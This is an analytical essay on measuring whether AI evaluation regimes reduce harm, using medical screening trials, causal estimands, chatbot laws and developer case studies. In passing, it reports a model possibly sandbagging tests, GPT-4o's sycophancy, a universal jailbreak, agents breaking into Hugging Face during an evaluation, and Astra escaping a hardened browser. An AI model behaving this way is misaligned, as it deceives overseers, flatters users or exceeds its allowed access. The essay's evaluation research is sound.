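# Measuring whether AI evaluations reduce harm

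## What AI evaluation regimes do and why their effect on harm is unmeasured

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, run before or after its release. An evaluation regime is a set of such tests together with the rules on who runs them, when, and what must follow from a result. Governments and developers use these regimes to reduce harm to people and property, for instance from an agent that breaks into computer networks or a model that helps a novice make a pathogen. Researchers mostly judge the tests by how well they detect dangerous capabilities or behaviour, and hardly anyone has tried to measure whether people suffer less harm because the tests exist. Medical researchers have faced the same question about medical tests for decades, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from medicine.

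### The main kinds of evaluation, and what may follow from them

A capability test measures whether a model can perform a particular task, such as writing a virology protocol or exploiting a software flaw. Many capability tests are benchmarks, which use fixed questions and grading rules so that evaluators can compare models. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that passing such a test shows that a model can do the task, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because it may only have needed a better set-up. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. After a later project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

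In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get around a model's restrictions, which can reveal unknown weaknesses. Safeguard tests measure how reliably refusals and filters work. For example, testers may give the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. The two overlap, and people use "red-teaming" loosely for both.

An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without a model, since a model may recite dangerous facts that anyone could have found online. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this uplift, the extra ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools give, a core safety metric. According to the paper, evaluations of the most advanced models still rely on static benchmarks, outside annotators and red-teaming.

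All of these can take place before release. Monitoring after release covers how a system behaves once real users have it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues for such monitoring on the ground that testing before release cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex social and technical settings.

Before release, these tests measure something that precedes harm rather than harm itself. For biological attacks, for example, evaluators measure the accuracy of a protocol or the time a volunteer needs to draft a plan. An explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls many of these metrics proxies for the actual risk. A proxy stands in for the outcome endpoint, which is the harm that the regime exists to reduce.

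Developers run many evaluations on their own models, and government institutes and outside organisations run others. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), and regulators have begun to treat these as the main empirical basis for oversight decisions.

After a worrying result, the developer may retrain the model, add a filter, limit who can use it, delay the release or drop it. Some developers have written down such responses in advance. The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies, as Barnett and Thiergart describe them, relied on a "safety buffer", in which evaluators look for weaker precursors of a dangerous capability and the developer strengthens protections before the capability arrives. A result may also change nothing. *The Watchtower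 Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating frontier AI, repeats an old warning that audits of any kind can decay into rituals that produce paperwork without providing assurance.

### The test-treatment chain

A test does not protect anyone directly. It produces information, and the information has to travel through several hands before it changes what happens to people. Researchers who study medical tests call the whole route a test-treatment strategy. Applied to AI, the chain has five steps:

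1. **Test.** Evaluators examine the system that people will use, or one close enough to it.
2. **Result.** The test reveals a danger that is really there, and raises no alarm where there is none.
3. **Decision.** Someone with authority over the system decides differently from how they would have decided without the result.
4. **Response.** The developer, deployer or regulator carries the decision out, as a fix, a restriction, a delay or a withdrawal.
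5. **Outcome.** Because of the response, people suffer less harm.

A test's usefulness depends on the whole chain, but its accuracy concerns only the second step. Medical researchers express accuracy as sensitivity, the share of real cases that a test catches, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, built a framework for trials of tests on this distinction. In their framework, a test's value depends on how it affects patients' health, and accuracy is only part of that. *Defining the clinical pathway in Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test with 99% accuracy, which may do patients no good if no effective treatment exists.

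An accurate test can also lose its value before treatment, when doctors decide what to prescribe. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Zhang, Phillips and van der Laan, 2026) separates two properties. Explanatory effectiveness is how well a result shows who would benefit from a treatment, beyond what doctors already knew. Pragmatic effectiveness is the difference in the same patients' expected health between their doctors deciding with the result and deciding without it. A test can score well on the first and zero on the second if doctors would have prescribed the same treatment anyway. The paper shows that pragmatic effectiveness comes entirely from patients whose treatment differs under the two ways of deciding, so it depends on how many such patients there are and how much better they do with the result.

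The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose that a regime tests 100 releases and that the results change the decision on four of them. The results can reduce harm only through those four decisions, however accurate the other 96 tests were. Developers may also build all 100 more carefully because they expect a test, which is a real benefit but does not depend on anyone reading a result. If a model fails a safeguard test but its developer would have added the same filter a week later anyway, the case is like that of the patient whose prescription does not change.

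### A test that found cancers early and did not save lives

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) followed a test through the entire chain. Ovarian cancer seemed a good candidate for screening because more than 90% of women survive it when doctors find it at stage I, but doctors find most cases at stage III or IV, when survival is poor.

Between 2001 and 2005 the investigators invited 1,243,282 women in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and randomised 202,638 of them, all postmenopausal and aged 50 to 74. A quarter received annual multimodal screening, which began with a blood test for the protein CA125. An algorithm compared the result with the woman's earlier ones, and she had an ultrasound scan if the pattern looked suspicious. Another quarter received an annual ultrasound scan, and half received no screening. Screening stopped at the end of 2011, and the investigators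 tracked cancers and deaths through national registries until June 2020, with a median follow-up of 16.3 years.

*Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reported the final results. The percentages in the table compare each screened group with the unscreened group, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Women analysed | Ovarian or tubal cancers | Stage I diagnoses | Stage IV diagnoses | Deaths from the disease |
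|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal screening | 50,625 | 522 | +47.2% (19.7 to 81.1) | −24.5% (−41.8 to −2.0) | 296 (5.8 per 1,000 women) |
| Ultrasound screening | 50,623 | 517 | +17.0% (−6.4 to 46.2) | +3.4% (−18.2 to 30.8) | 291 (5.7 per 1,000 women) |
| No screening | 101,314 | 1,016 | – | – | 619 (6.1 per 1,000 women) |

Only multimodal screening clearly moved diagnoses to an earlier stage, and neither kind of screening reduced deaths by a statistically significant amount. The best estimate for multimodal screening was a 4% lower death rate, with an interval from 17% lower to 10% higher. A small benefit is still possible, but not one as large as people had hoped for from the shift in stage.

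Earlier results had looked better. Jacobs, Menon and colleagues (2016), in *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial*, reported a sensitivity of 84% for multimodal screening and 73% for ultrasound. After a median follow-up of 11 years, they estimated that multimodal screening had reduced deaths by 15%. The reduction was not statistically significant. The investigators thought the gap would widen with time, but it shrank. Whether or not screening prevented deaths, it led surgeons to operate on 488 women in the multimodal group and 1,634 in the ultrasound group who turned out to have no cancer, and about 3% of these women had complications.

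*Tumour stage, treatment, and survival of women with high-grade serous tubo-ovarian cancer* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2023) examined where screening had failed. It compared 259 women in the multimodal screening group with 520 in the unscreened group, all of whom had the aggressive type of tumour that causes most of the deaths. Fewer of the screened women had advanced disease (75% against 86%), more had surgery as their first treatment (61% against 42%), and surgeons more often removed all visible tumour (46% against 30%). First-line combination chemotherapy, the recommended drug treatment for all but the earliest stages, was no more common than without screening (55% against 56%). Eighteen years after randomisation, 21% of the screened patients were alive, against 14% of the others, but the difference disappeared when the investigators counted all the women in the two groups,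 not only those with this cancer.

The main failure therefore came between the fourth step and the fifth: doctors responded, but their response did not change enough outcomes. The investigators attribute this to the biology of the tumours and to treatment that improved only modestly. An outside commentary, *Next steps in the early detection of ovarian cancer*, also suggests inadequate therapy as a possible cause. The test was partly at fault too, because it caught too few tumours early enough, and the incidence of stage III cancers, the largest group, barely fell. This later analysis was exploratory, so its account of the causes is less certain than the count of deaths. Menon and colleagues are firm that future trials of ovarian screening should not use stage at diagnosis, or better treatment, as a substitute for deaths.

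The number of dangerous behaviours a developer's testers caught before release is similar to a count of stage I cancers. It may well be good news, but it comes from the second step of the chain and doesn't show whether harm fell.

### Three obstacles to measuring the effect for AI

Catastrophic harms are rare, which makes it hard to measure whether a regime reduces them. UKCTOCS, a trial of ovarian cancer screening, needed about 200,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall in deaths from the disease, which killed roughly six in every thousand unscreened women. No one is on record as having started a pandemic with an AI system's help, so the count so far would be zero whether a regime had prevented one or achieved nothing. Effects on more common harms, such as bad advice or fraud, are easier to measure. Choosing sample sizes and proxies for rare harms is a separate subject.

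An evaluation regime's effect is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that the same systems and people would have seen without the regime, which cannot be observed. If a developer repairs a flaw before release, nobody observes what the unrepaired model would have done to its users, and if the developer withholds the model, it has no users to observe. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, analyzes a commercial version of this problem, in which the outcomes are product metrics rather than harms. Once a company accepts or rejects changes on test scores alone, it stops measuring how those changes perform with users. The scores can then become worse predictors of those outcomes without anyone noticing, unless the company tests a random share of the changes in a live experiment regardless of their scores.

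In the UKCTOCS trial, unscreened women served as the comparison group, and only about 4% of those who answered a later questionnaire had obtained screening elsewhere. Frontier AI has almost no such group if every major laboratory evaluates its models. Even when harm occurs, its cause may be unclear. *The Watchtower Imperative* lists separating harm caused by AI from social, economic and educational influences as an unsolved methodological problem.

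The remaining obstacle is that, as of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised comparison of evaluated and unevaluated AI deployments that measures harm as the outcome. Existing uplift trials randomise access to AI, so they can show whether a model adds danger but not whether running the trial made anybody safer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes one that randomly gave 153 novices either a language model or only the internet for eight weeks of laboratory work, including the steps for reconstructing a virus. The model, from mid-2025, did not significantly raise success across the three core tasks taken together. Everyone in the study was part of the same evaluation, so there was no unevaluated group for comparison. The same limitation applies to the uplift trials that Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*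 through interviews with 16 practitioners.

In a related study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues (2026) generated a candidate model's responses in simulated conversations, estimated how often it would misbehave, and compared the estimates with what happened after four releases in the GPT-5 series. For one of these, GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before seeing the outcome. The estimates were informative, which is better evidence of accuracy than exists for most evaluations. But this is still evidence about the second step, because the study measured misbehaviour rather than injury and had no comparison group of untested releases.

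Medicine also has few trials that randomise a whole test-treatment strategy, and most studies of medical tests measure only accuracy. But medical researchers can run such trials when they choose to, with hundreds of thousands of separate patients. AI differs from medicine in two ways that change what a trial could look like.

### Where the medical comparison breaks down

An AI developer can retrain the model that was tested, and if the retraining works, every copy becomes safer at once. Doctors who find a disease through screening have to treat something they did not design. In this respect the fourth step is more powerful in AI than in oncology, and the ovarian result gives no reason to expect that AI responses will fail.

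The same freedom makes test results harder to trust, because a developer can train the model to pass. CSET describes this as "teaching to the test", where the score improves, possibly at the expense of other aims, but the danger may remain. Barnett and Thiergart also consider the possibility that a misaligned model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform. In medicine, by contrast, a patient can't study for a blood test and a tumour doesn't deliberately hide from a scan. Developers can also respond before any test has taken place, and a study that counts changes only from the day of the result will miss this anticipation effect.

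The other difference is that a few AI systems serve almost everyone. Random assignment made the three groups in UKCTOCS similar because the trial had 202,638 women. With six or eight leading models, it could easily put all the most dangerous ones in the same group. Studying millions of conversations with one model does not solve this problem, because they all share that model's flaws and its developer's decision. Models are also less separate than patients, since a user whom one model refuses can take the same request to another. Some of the harm that a restriction removes from the tested system may then occur through an unrestricted one, an effect known as displacement. A study that follows only the tested system would count that harm as prevented.

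## Stating the comparison to be measured

To answer "do evaluations work?" with data, researchers must first specify which evaluations, compared with what, for whom and against which harm. Medical researchers do this by describing a target trial, the randomised trial that would answer their question, even if nobody could run it. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) lists what the description must contain, and the same list works for an evaluation regime. It covers who is eligible, which strategies the trial compares, how investigators assign people to them, the outcome, when follow-up starts and ends, and which quantities the investigators contrast.

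### The effect as a difference between two amounts of harm

Fix a population and a period. Let Y(1) be the harm that those people would suffer under the regime, and Y(0) the harm that the same people would suffer over the same period under a stated alternative. The regime's effect is

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

so a negative number means that the regime reduced harm. Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes, because either could happen but only one does. The one that doesn't happen is the counterfactual. Suppose that 75 children in a state would seriously harm themselves under a regime and 100 would do so without it. The effect is then −25, or a 25% reduction. If a study covers many chatbots, each has its own pair of potential outcomes, and the usual target is the average difference.

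The subtraction removes harm that would have happened anyway. *WA considers requiring AI companies to add mental health safeguards*, in The Spokesman-Review, reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or about 1.2 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Many of them would have been suicidal without a chatbot, so the figure does not measure damage, though it is sometimes read that way. Those who would harm themselves either way are counted in both Y(1) and Y(0), so their harm cancels out.

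### Choosing the harm, the alternative, the unit and the period

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, shows why these choices matter. The governor approved it on 10 September 2026. It covers companion chatbots, roughly those that can simulate a social relationship. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm", though the provision sets no pass mark, and the operator must take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds.

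The harms the law covers include physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. Counting them all together would give a suicide the same weight as a privacy breach, so a study has to pick a harm and a severity, such as self-harm that leads to hospital treatment or death.

Researchers often have good reasons to measure outcomes milder than serious harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts outcomes that fall short of "significant harm", mainly because causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. Such outcomes are proxies for injuries, and a model's replies are more distant proxies. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI claimed a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. On suicide-related prompts, compliance with its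 rules rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In both cases, Y is a property of ChatGPT's replies.

Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, want researchers who use data a platform already records to explain how those data relate to people's welfare. California's earlier chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service, according to a California Legislature analysis. Referrals can rise because chatbots recognise distress more often or because more users are in distress, so an increase could mean either less harm or more.

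Researchers must also decide whether to count only the self-harm that someone has linked to a chatbot or all self-harm in the population. Counting all self-harm includes any that shifts to other products, but it makes the outcome much noisier.

The alternative to the regime could be no testing, voluntary testing or a lighter legal requirement. Suppose a state would have 120 serious injuries a year with no testing, 100 with an older law and voluntary testing, and 75 under a new law. The new law would prevent 45 injuries a year compared with no testing, and 25 compared with the older law and voluntary testing. A legislator deciding whether to pass the new law needs the second figure.

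Without Adam's Law, California would still have some protection. A California State Assembly analysis notes that existing law requires operators to maintain a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and OpenAI was improving ChatGPT's replies before Adam's Law passed. Other states don't provide a clean comparison with no regulation either. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* describes a dozen laws, so comparing California with one of those states would estimate the difference between two sets of rules.

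The **unit** that comes under the regime or stays outside it can be a model release, a developer, a deployer or a whole jurisdiction. Writing each unit's harm as Y(1) under the regime and Y(0) outside it makes sense only if that harm doesn't depend on whether other units are under the regime. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) states this "no interference" assumption for experiments in which people talk to an AI. Evaluation regimes can easily violate it. If only California has the regime, a developer that repairs a model for California may ship the same model in Nevada. That makes Nevada safer too, so comparing the two states understates how much the regime reduces harm.

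Individual releases give a study the most units, but they are the least independent. Adam's Law, for example, lets an operator complete one risk assessment for a set of comparable chatbots. Jurisdictions contain more of the spillover, but there are few of them. Wilder and Zhou describe the same problem with algorithms that a whole hospital or school uses, where researchers have to randomise entire groups. A sensible rule is to choose the smallest unit that contains most of the spillover. That may be the deployer if the response is a parental control in one app, or the developer if the response is a change to a model that many apps use.

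**Period.** Operators had almost ten months between the signing of Adam's Law and the start of its release duties. A study that uses the first half of 2027 as its "before" period would include chatbots already improved for the law, and would therefore underestimate the law's effect. The end date also determines which effect the study estimates. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) gives the effect of quitting social media for one week as an example of a precisely stated effect. Stating the duration makes it clear that a one-week trial does not estimate the effect of quitting for a year. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that much of what people know about interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures.

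### Three routes by which a regime can reduce harm

A regime can reduce harm through the test-treatment chain, when someone responds to a problem that a test detects, or through the anticipation effect, which occurs before any test takes place. It can also inform third parties, such as parents choosing a product, insurers, journalists, or other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

Adam's Law gives third parties limited information. An operator that admits children must publish a high-level description of its protections, but the provision on risk assessments requires it only to document the results. Any audit report the attorney general obtains stays confidential.

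The anticipation effect can be the larger part of what a regime achieves. Suppose 30 of 100 chatbots would encourage self-harm if their developers expected no test. Because they expect one, the developers repair 20 beforehand. The test catches eight of the remaining ten, and the developers repair those too. A study that counts only repairs made after failed tests would find eight, although the regime produced 28. If the developers had repaired all 30 beforehand, no chatbot would have failed, and the same study would have found that the regime had no effect.

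Anticipating a test can also increase harm. Adam's Law requires an assessment only for new or substantially modified chatbots, so an operator could release one in June 2027 and then put off substantial updates, including ones that would make it safer. Nobody would record a failed test in that case either. To measure both effects of anticipation, a study has to start before developers learn that they will face a test and follow both the systems that pass and those that never take it.

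### Counting every system assigned to the regime

Some companies will leave a regime or find a way around it, for example by falling outside its legal definition of a chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* distinguishes laws that define companion chatbots by what a system can do, how it behaves, or what its developer intends, and the definition determines who has to comply. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to get some of their key products exempted. Adam's Law exempts operators from most of its duties, including the risk assessment, if they bar children from using their chatbots.

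Leaving such operators out of the count can make a law appear to reduce harm when it has had no effect. Suppose that 80 careful operators each have one serious injury a year among their users, and 20 careless ones each have five. The average is 1.8 injuries per operator. A new law requires only what the careful operators already do, and the careless ones ignore it, so nobody's behaviour changes. If researchers study only the operators that complied, they find an average of one injury per operator, 44% below the old average.

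Clinical trials avoid this by comparing people according to the group investigators assigned them to, whether or not they took the treatment. This gives the effect of assignment, or intention-to-treat effect. For a regime, it means comparing all the companies the rules were meant to cover, including those that evade the test, with the same companies under the alternative. Hernán and colleagues argue that this gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of assignment, in reply to researchers' frequent complaint that non-compliance biases the estimate towards zero. For a government, the effect of assignment is the effect of the law at the level of compliance it actually gets.

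A government might also want to know what would happen if it enforced the law fully. This is the per-protocol effect, which Hernán and colleagues define as the effect if everybody had followed the protocol. Many people confuse it with the effect among those who did follow the protocol. The definition requires a clear account of what counts as following it. In their example, the protocol tells patients to stop taking a drug if it causes serious side effects. A patient who stops for that reason is still following the protocol, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor is not. By the same reasoning, an operator that bars children is following Adam's Law, but one that admits them and skips the assessment is breaking it.

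A third quantity, the complier average causal effect, covers only participants who comply with their assignment. It still compares their outcomes with what those outcomes would have been otherwise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting it separately from the intention-to-treat effect because the two measure different things.

Counting by assignment requires a list of the systems the regime covers, drawn up before anyone has reacted to the regime. California doesn't seem to have such a list. A California Legislature analysis of SB 1119 says the number of operators in the state is unknown, and cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps worldwide, with new ones appearing constantly. A researcher evaluating the law would first have to compile the list, for example from app stores.

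### Two effects of one self-harm test

Adam's Law does not prescribe a particular test. Suppose operators comply by sending each new chatbot simulated messages from a suicidal teenager, grading its replies, and fixing it if it does badly. Two quantities could then be called "the effect of the evaluation".

| | Effect of testing a finished chatbot | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One chatbot release | California |
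| Alternative | The same chatbot, released without the test | The older law and voluntary testing |
| People counted | Children who would use that chatbot | All children in the state, whether or not they use chatbots |
| Outcome | Self-harm leading to hospital treatment or death | The same |
| Period | One year from release | From the signing of the law to the end of 2029 |
| Routes included | Detection and response | All three |

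The effect of testing the finished chatbot can be much smaller than the effect of the law. Suppose one chatbot serves every child in the state, and without the law there would be 100 serious injuries in one year. The operator expects a test and improves the chatbot, which would reduce the number to 80 even if the test never took place. The test then finds a remaining flaw, and repairing it reduces the number to 75. The effect of testing the finished chatbot is 75 − 80 = −5, and the effect of the law is 75 − 100 = −25. Reporting −5 as the effect of the law would leave out 20 of the 25 prevented injuries, which were prevented because the operator anticipated the test.

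Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that heavy-handed rules could leave distressed users worse off by ending conversations that help them. They cite a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. This is weak evidence that the app prevented deaths, because it relies on users' own accounts and has no comparison group. But the possibility is serious enough that a study of the law's effects should also count the children who lose access. If some operators responded to the law by shutting children out, it could do harm overall even if testing improved the chatbots that stayed open to them.

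### Stating bounds when the counterfactual is out of reach

When an analyst has no comparison group and cannot estimate Y(0) with any confidence, they can still give the range of effects compatible with the data and a stated assumption. Suppose a state has 100,000 children and 75 of them seriously harm themselves in the year after a law takes effect. With no assumption, the number without the law could be anything from zero to 100,000, so the effect lies between −99,925 and +75, a range too wide to be useful.

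Suppose the number was between 60 and 110 in each of the previous ten years. If we assume it would have stayed in that range without the law, the effect lies between −35 and +15. If children's use of chatbots has been growing quickly, the old range may be too low, and the analyst should raise the upper figure. Raising it to 140 moves the most favourable estimate to −65. Assuming that the law did no harm on balance would rule out effects above zero, but Miers and Yeh dispute that assumption. Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds would not narrow with more data of the same kind. Narrowing them requires a better-supported assumption or a comparison group.

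Some assumptions can be checked. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use data from an earlier randomised trial to bound the effect of a new diagnostic model that hasn't been trialled. They assume, among other things, that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. If patients in the earlier trial did better on average where one model was wrong than where another was right, the assumption is false, though passing this check doesn't prove it true. The equivalent assumption for AI evaluation regimes would be that repairing a real flaw never leaves users worse off, but it can't be checked this way because those regimes have no earlier trial.

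Even if we knew both totals, 75 injuries with the law and 100 without it, we would not know how many children the law had hurt. It might have prevented 25 injuries and caused none, or prevented all 100 and caused 75 among other children. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) develops bounds on harm that arises through several causal pathways. It recommends using the bounds to support decisions, not as guarantees about individuals, and lets decision-makers choose whether to judge harm in total or person by person.

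## Checking whether evaluation results change decisions

When a developer restricts a model after a bad evaluation result, it may have done so because of the result, or it may have already planned to. Telling these apart requires a complete list of findings, to see how often a response followed, and a closer study of individual decisions, to see whether the result caused them.

### Keeping a register of findings

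The list, or register, has one entry for every test, including tests that found nothing. Each entry gives the model version, the tester, the finding, the date on which decision-makers received it, and any threshold and response that the developer had committed to beforehand. It also records what the developer was planning before the result came in, what it decided afterwards, and whether it carried the decision out. Filled in from public information, four well-known cases would look like this:

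| System | Finding | Response stated in advance | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off | None published | Launched it, then withdrew it after three days |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | Two security flaws | None published | Repaired them within one business day |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Critical cyber capability could not be ruled out | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | Paused some work, added controls, limited access to cyber features |
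| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations | A "bar", with no figure given | Cancelled the release |

The public record has almost nothing on what developers had planned before a finding, which is the most useful part of a register entry. Suppose a register holds 50 serious findings, and a fix or restriction followed 30 of them (60%). If the developer had already scheduled 12 of those 30 responses, at most 18 of the 50 findings (36%) changed a decision.

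The register should include results from tests that found no problem, because these change decisions too. A developer may release a model or loosen its restrictions because of such a result. If the test missed a real danger, that decision can increase harm.

The register should also keep a copy of the developer's safety policy as it stood on the day of the test. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of twelve AI developers' safety policies and found nine files that had been replaced with changed text under the same version label or web address. Someone who looks up the policy later could therefore judge the decision against a promise the developer had not yet made, or miss one it has since dropped.

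### Tracing the cause of one decision

Process tracing is a method from political science for working out what caused a single event. The researcher writes down the competing explanations, asks what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for it.

The first thing to check is timing, because a result can't have influenced decision-makers who hadn't seen it when they decided. Having seen it is only weak evidence that it influenced them, since many other things happen in the weeks before a launch. The reasons people gave internally are more informative, especially those recorded in minutes, messages and launch plans before anyone was preparing a public statement.

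The researcher then checks whether something other than the evaluation result explains the decision. The model may have been unfinished, or the company may have been responding to an accident, a regulator or bad press. These explanations rule out the result's influence only if the company would have made the same decision without it. A developer that delays a launch because it fears a bad result will hurt sales has still acted on the result, unless it would have delayed the launch anyway.

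How much a piece of evidence should count depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than under the other:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | the result was decisive) ÷ P(evidence | it was not)

A press release deserves much less weight than a dated plan as evidence that a safety test changed a decision. Suppose companies announce "we acted on our safety tests" in 90% of cases where they did and 60% of cases where they didn't. The announcement multiplies the odds that a company acted on its tests by 1.5, which raises a 50% chance to 60%. Now suppose a researcher finds a launch order dated the day before the result and cancelled the day after. If such records turn up in 50% of cases where the company acted on its tests and 5% of cases where it didn't, finding one multiplies the odds by ten and raises a 50% chance to 91%. Analysts will seldom have real figures for this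 calculation.

Three grades are enough to rate the evidence that an evaluation result changed a decision in the cases here. The evidence is strong if other explanations cannot account for the decision. It is moderate if the timing and the stated reasons fit, but either a serious alternative explanation remains or nobody outside the organization knows what it had planned before the result. It is weak if a response followed the result but something else explains the response about as well.

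### GPT-4o: testers had doubts and the launch went ahead

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update had looked good, and users who tried it in a live comparison had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

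The company's admission is strong evidence that the testers' doubts did not change the decision to launch, since a company has little reason to invent one. The effect of users' reactions on the decision to withdraw should not be credited to any evaluation before release. A register that accepted only scored tests would have missed this case, because the one correct warning had no score or threshold.

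OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and even if live comparisons looked good. Researchers could later check its decisions against this promise.

### Fixes after joint testing with government institutes

During 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested systems made by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025) that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. In some circumstances an attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

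The evidence that the finding caused the repair is strong, even though it comes from the developer. OpenAI could not have already planned to repair flaws it didn't know about, and neither public pressure nor a commercial delay would explain why it fixed those two flaws that day. Someone else might still have found them soon afterwards. The test spared users three months of exposure if OpenAI's own staff would otherwise have found the flaws three months later, and more harm if a criminal would have found them first.

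Anthropic's account from the same month, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, describes a larger response. The institutes found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. Anthropic said the discovery led it to restructure its safeguards instead of only patching that weakness. This is moderate evidence that the evaluation changed a decision. The finding explains the timing well, but a company that continually improves its safeguards might have made some of the same changes later in the year.

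Both companies were repairing products they intended to keep selling. A quick repair costs little, so these cases don't show whether either company would take an expensive step, such as canceling a release.

### GPT-6 Astra: a result and an accident in the same summer

The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra were a greater burden on OpenAI, and their cause is harder to isolate. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Earlier models had reached only High, the level below.

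OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that because of Astra's strong results in internal evaluations over the previous few days, the company concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and that it would monitor every use of the model as an agent, including during training. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the finding had prompted these steps, but Axios had the story from OpenAI, so this is not independent confirmation.

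Further tests led OpenAI to declare Astra Critical on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones, and it again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI said that day that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

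The main rival explanation is an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reports that it used the time to add monitoring of its agents and better isolate its testing environments. Those measures closely resemble the ones OpenAI announced for Astra on 7 August, so the company might have adopted most of them that month even if Astra had tested as harmless.

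The strength of the evidence therefore differs from one decision to another:

- **The two-week training pause: weak.** OpenAI itself attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) linked it more closely to the Astra finding, and quoted chief executive Sam Altman's explanation that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. It also pointed out that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave OpenAI another reason to look careful.
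- **The pause in work on Astra itself: moderate.** It came within a day of the conclusion and applied to the model that had produced the result. But the security requirements that decided which work had to stop were partly a response to the accident.
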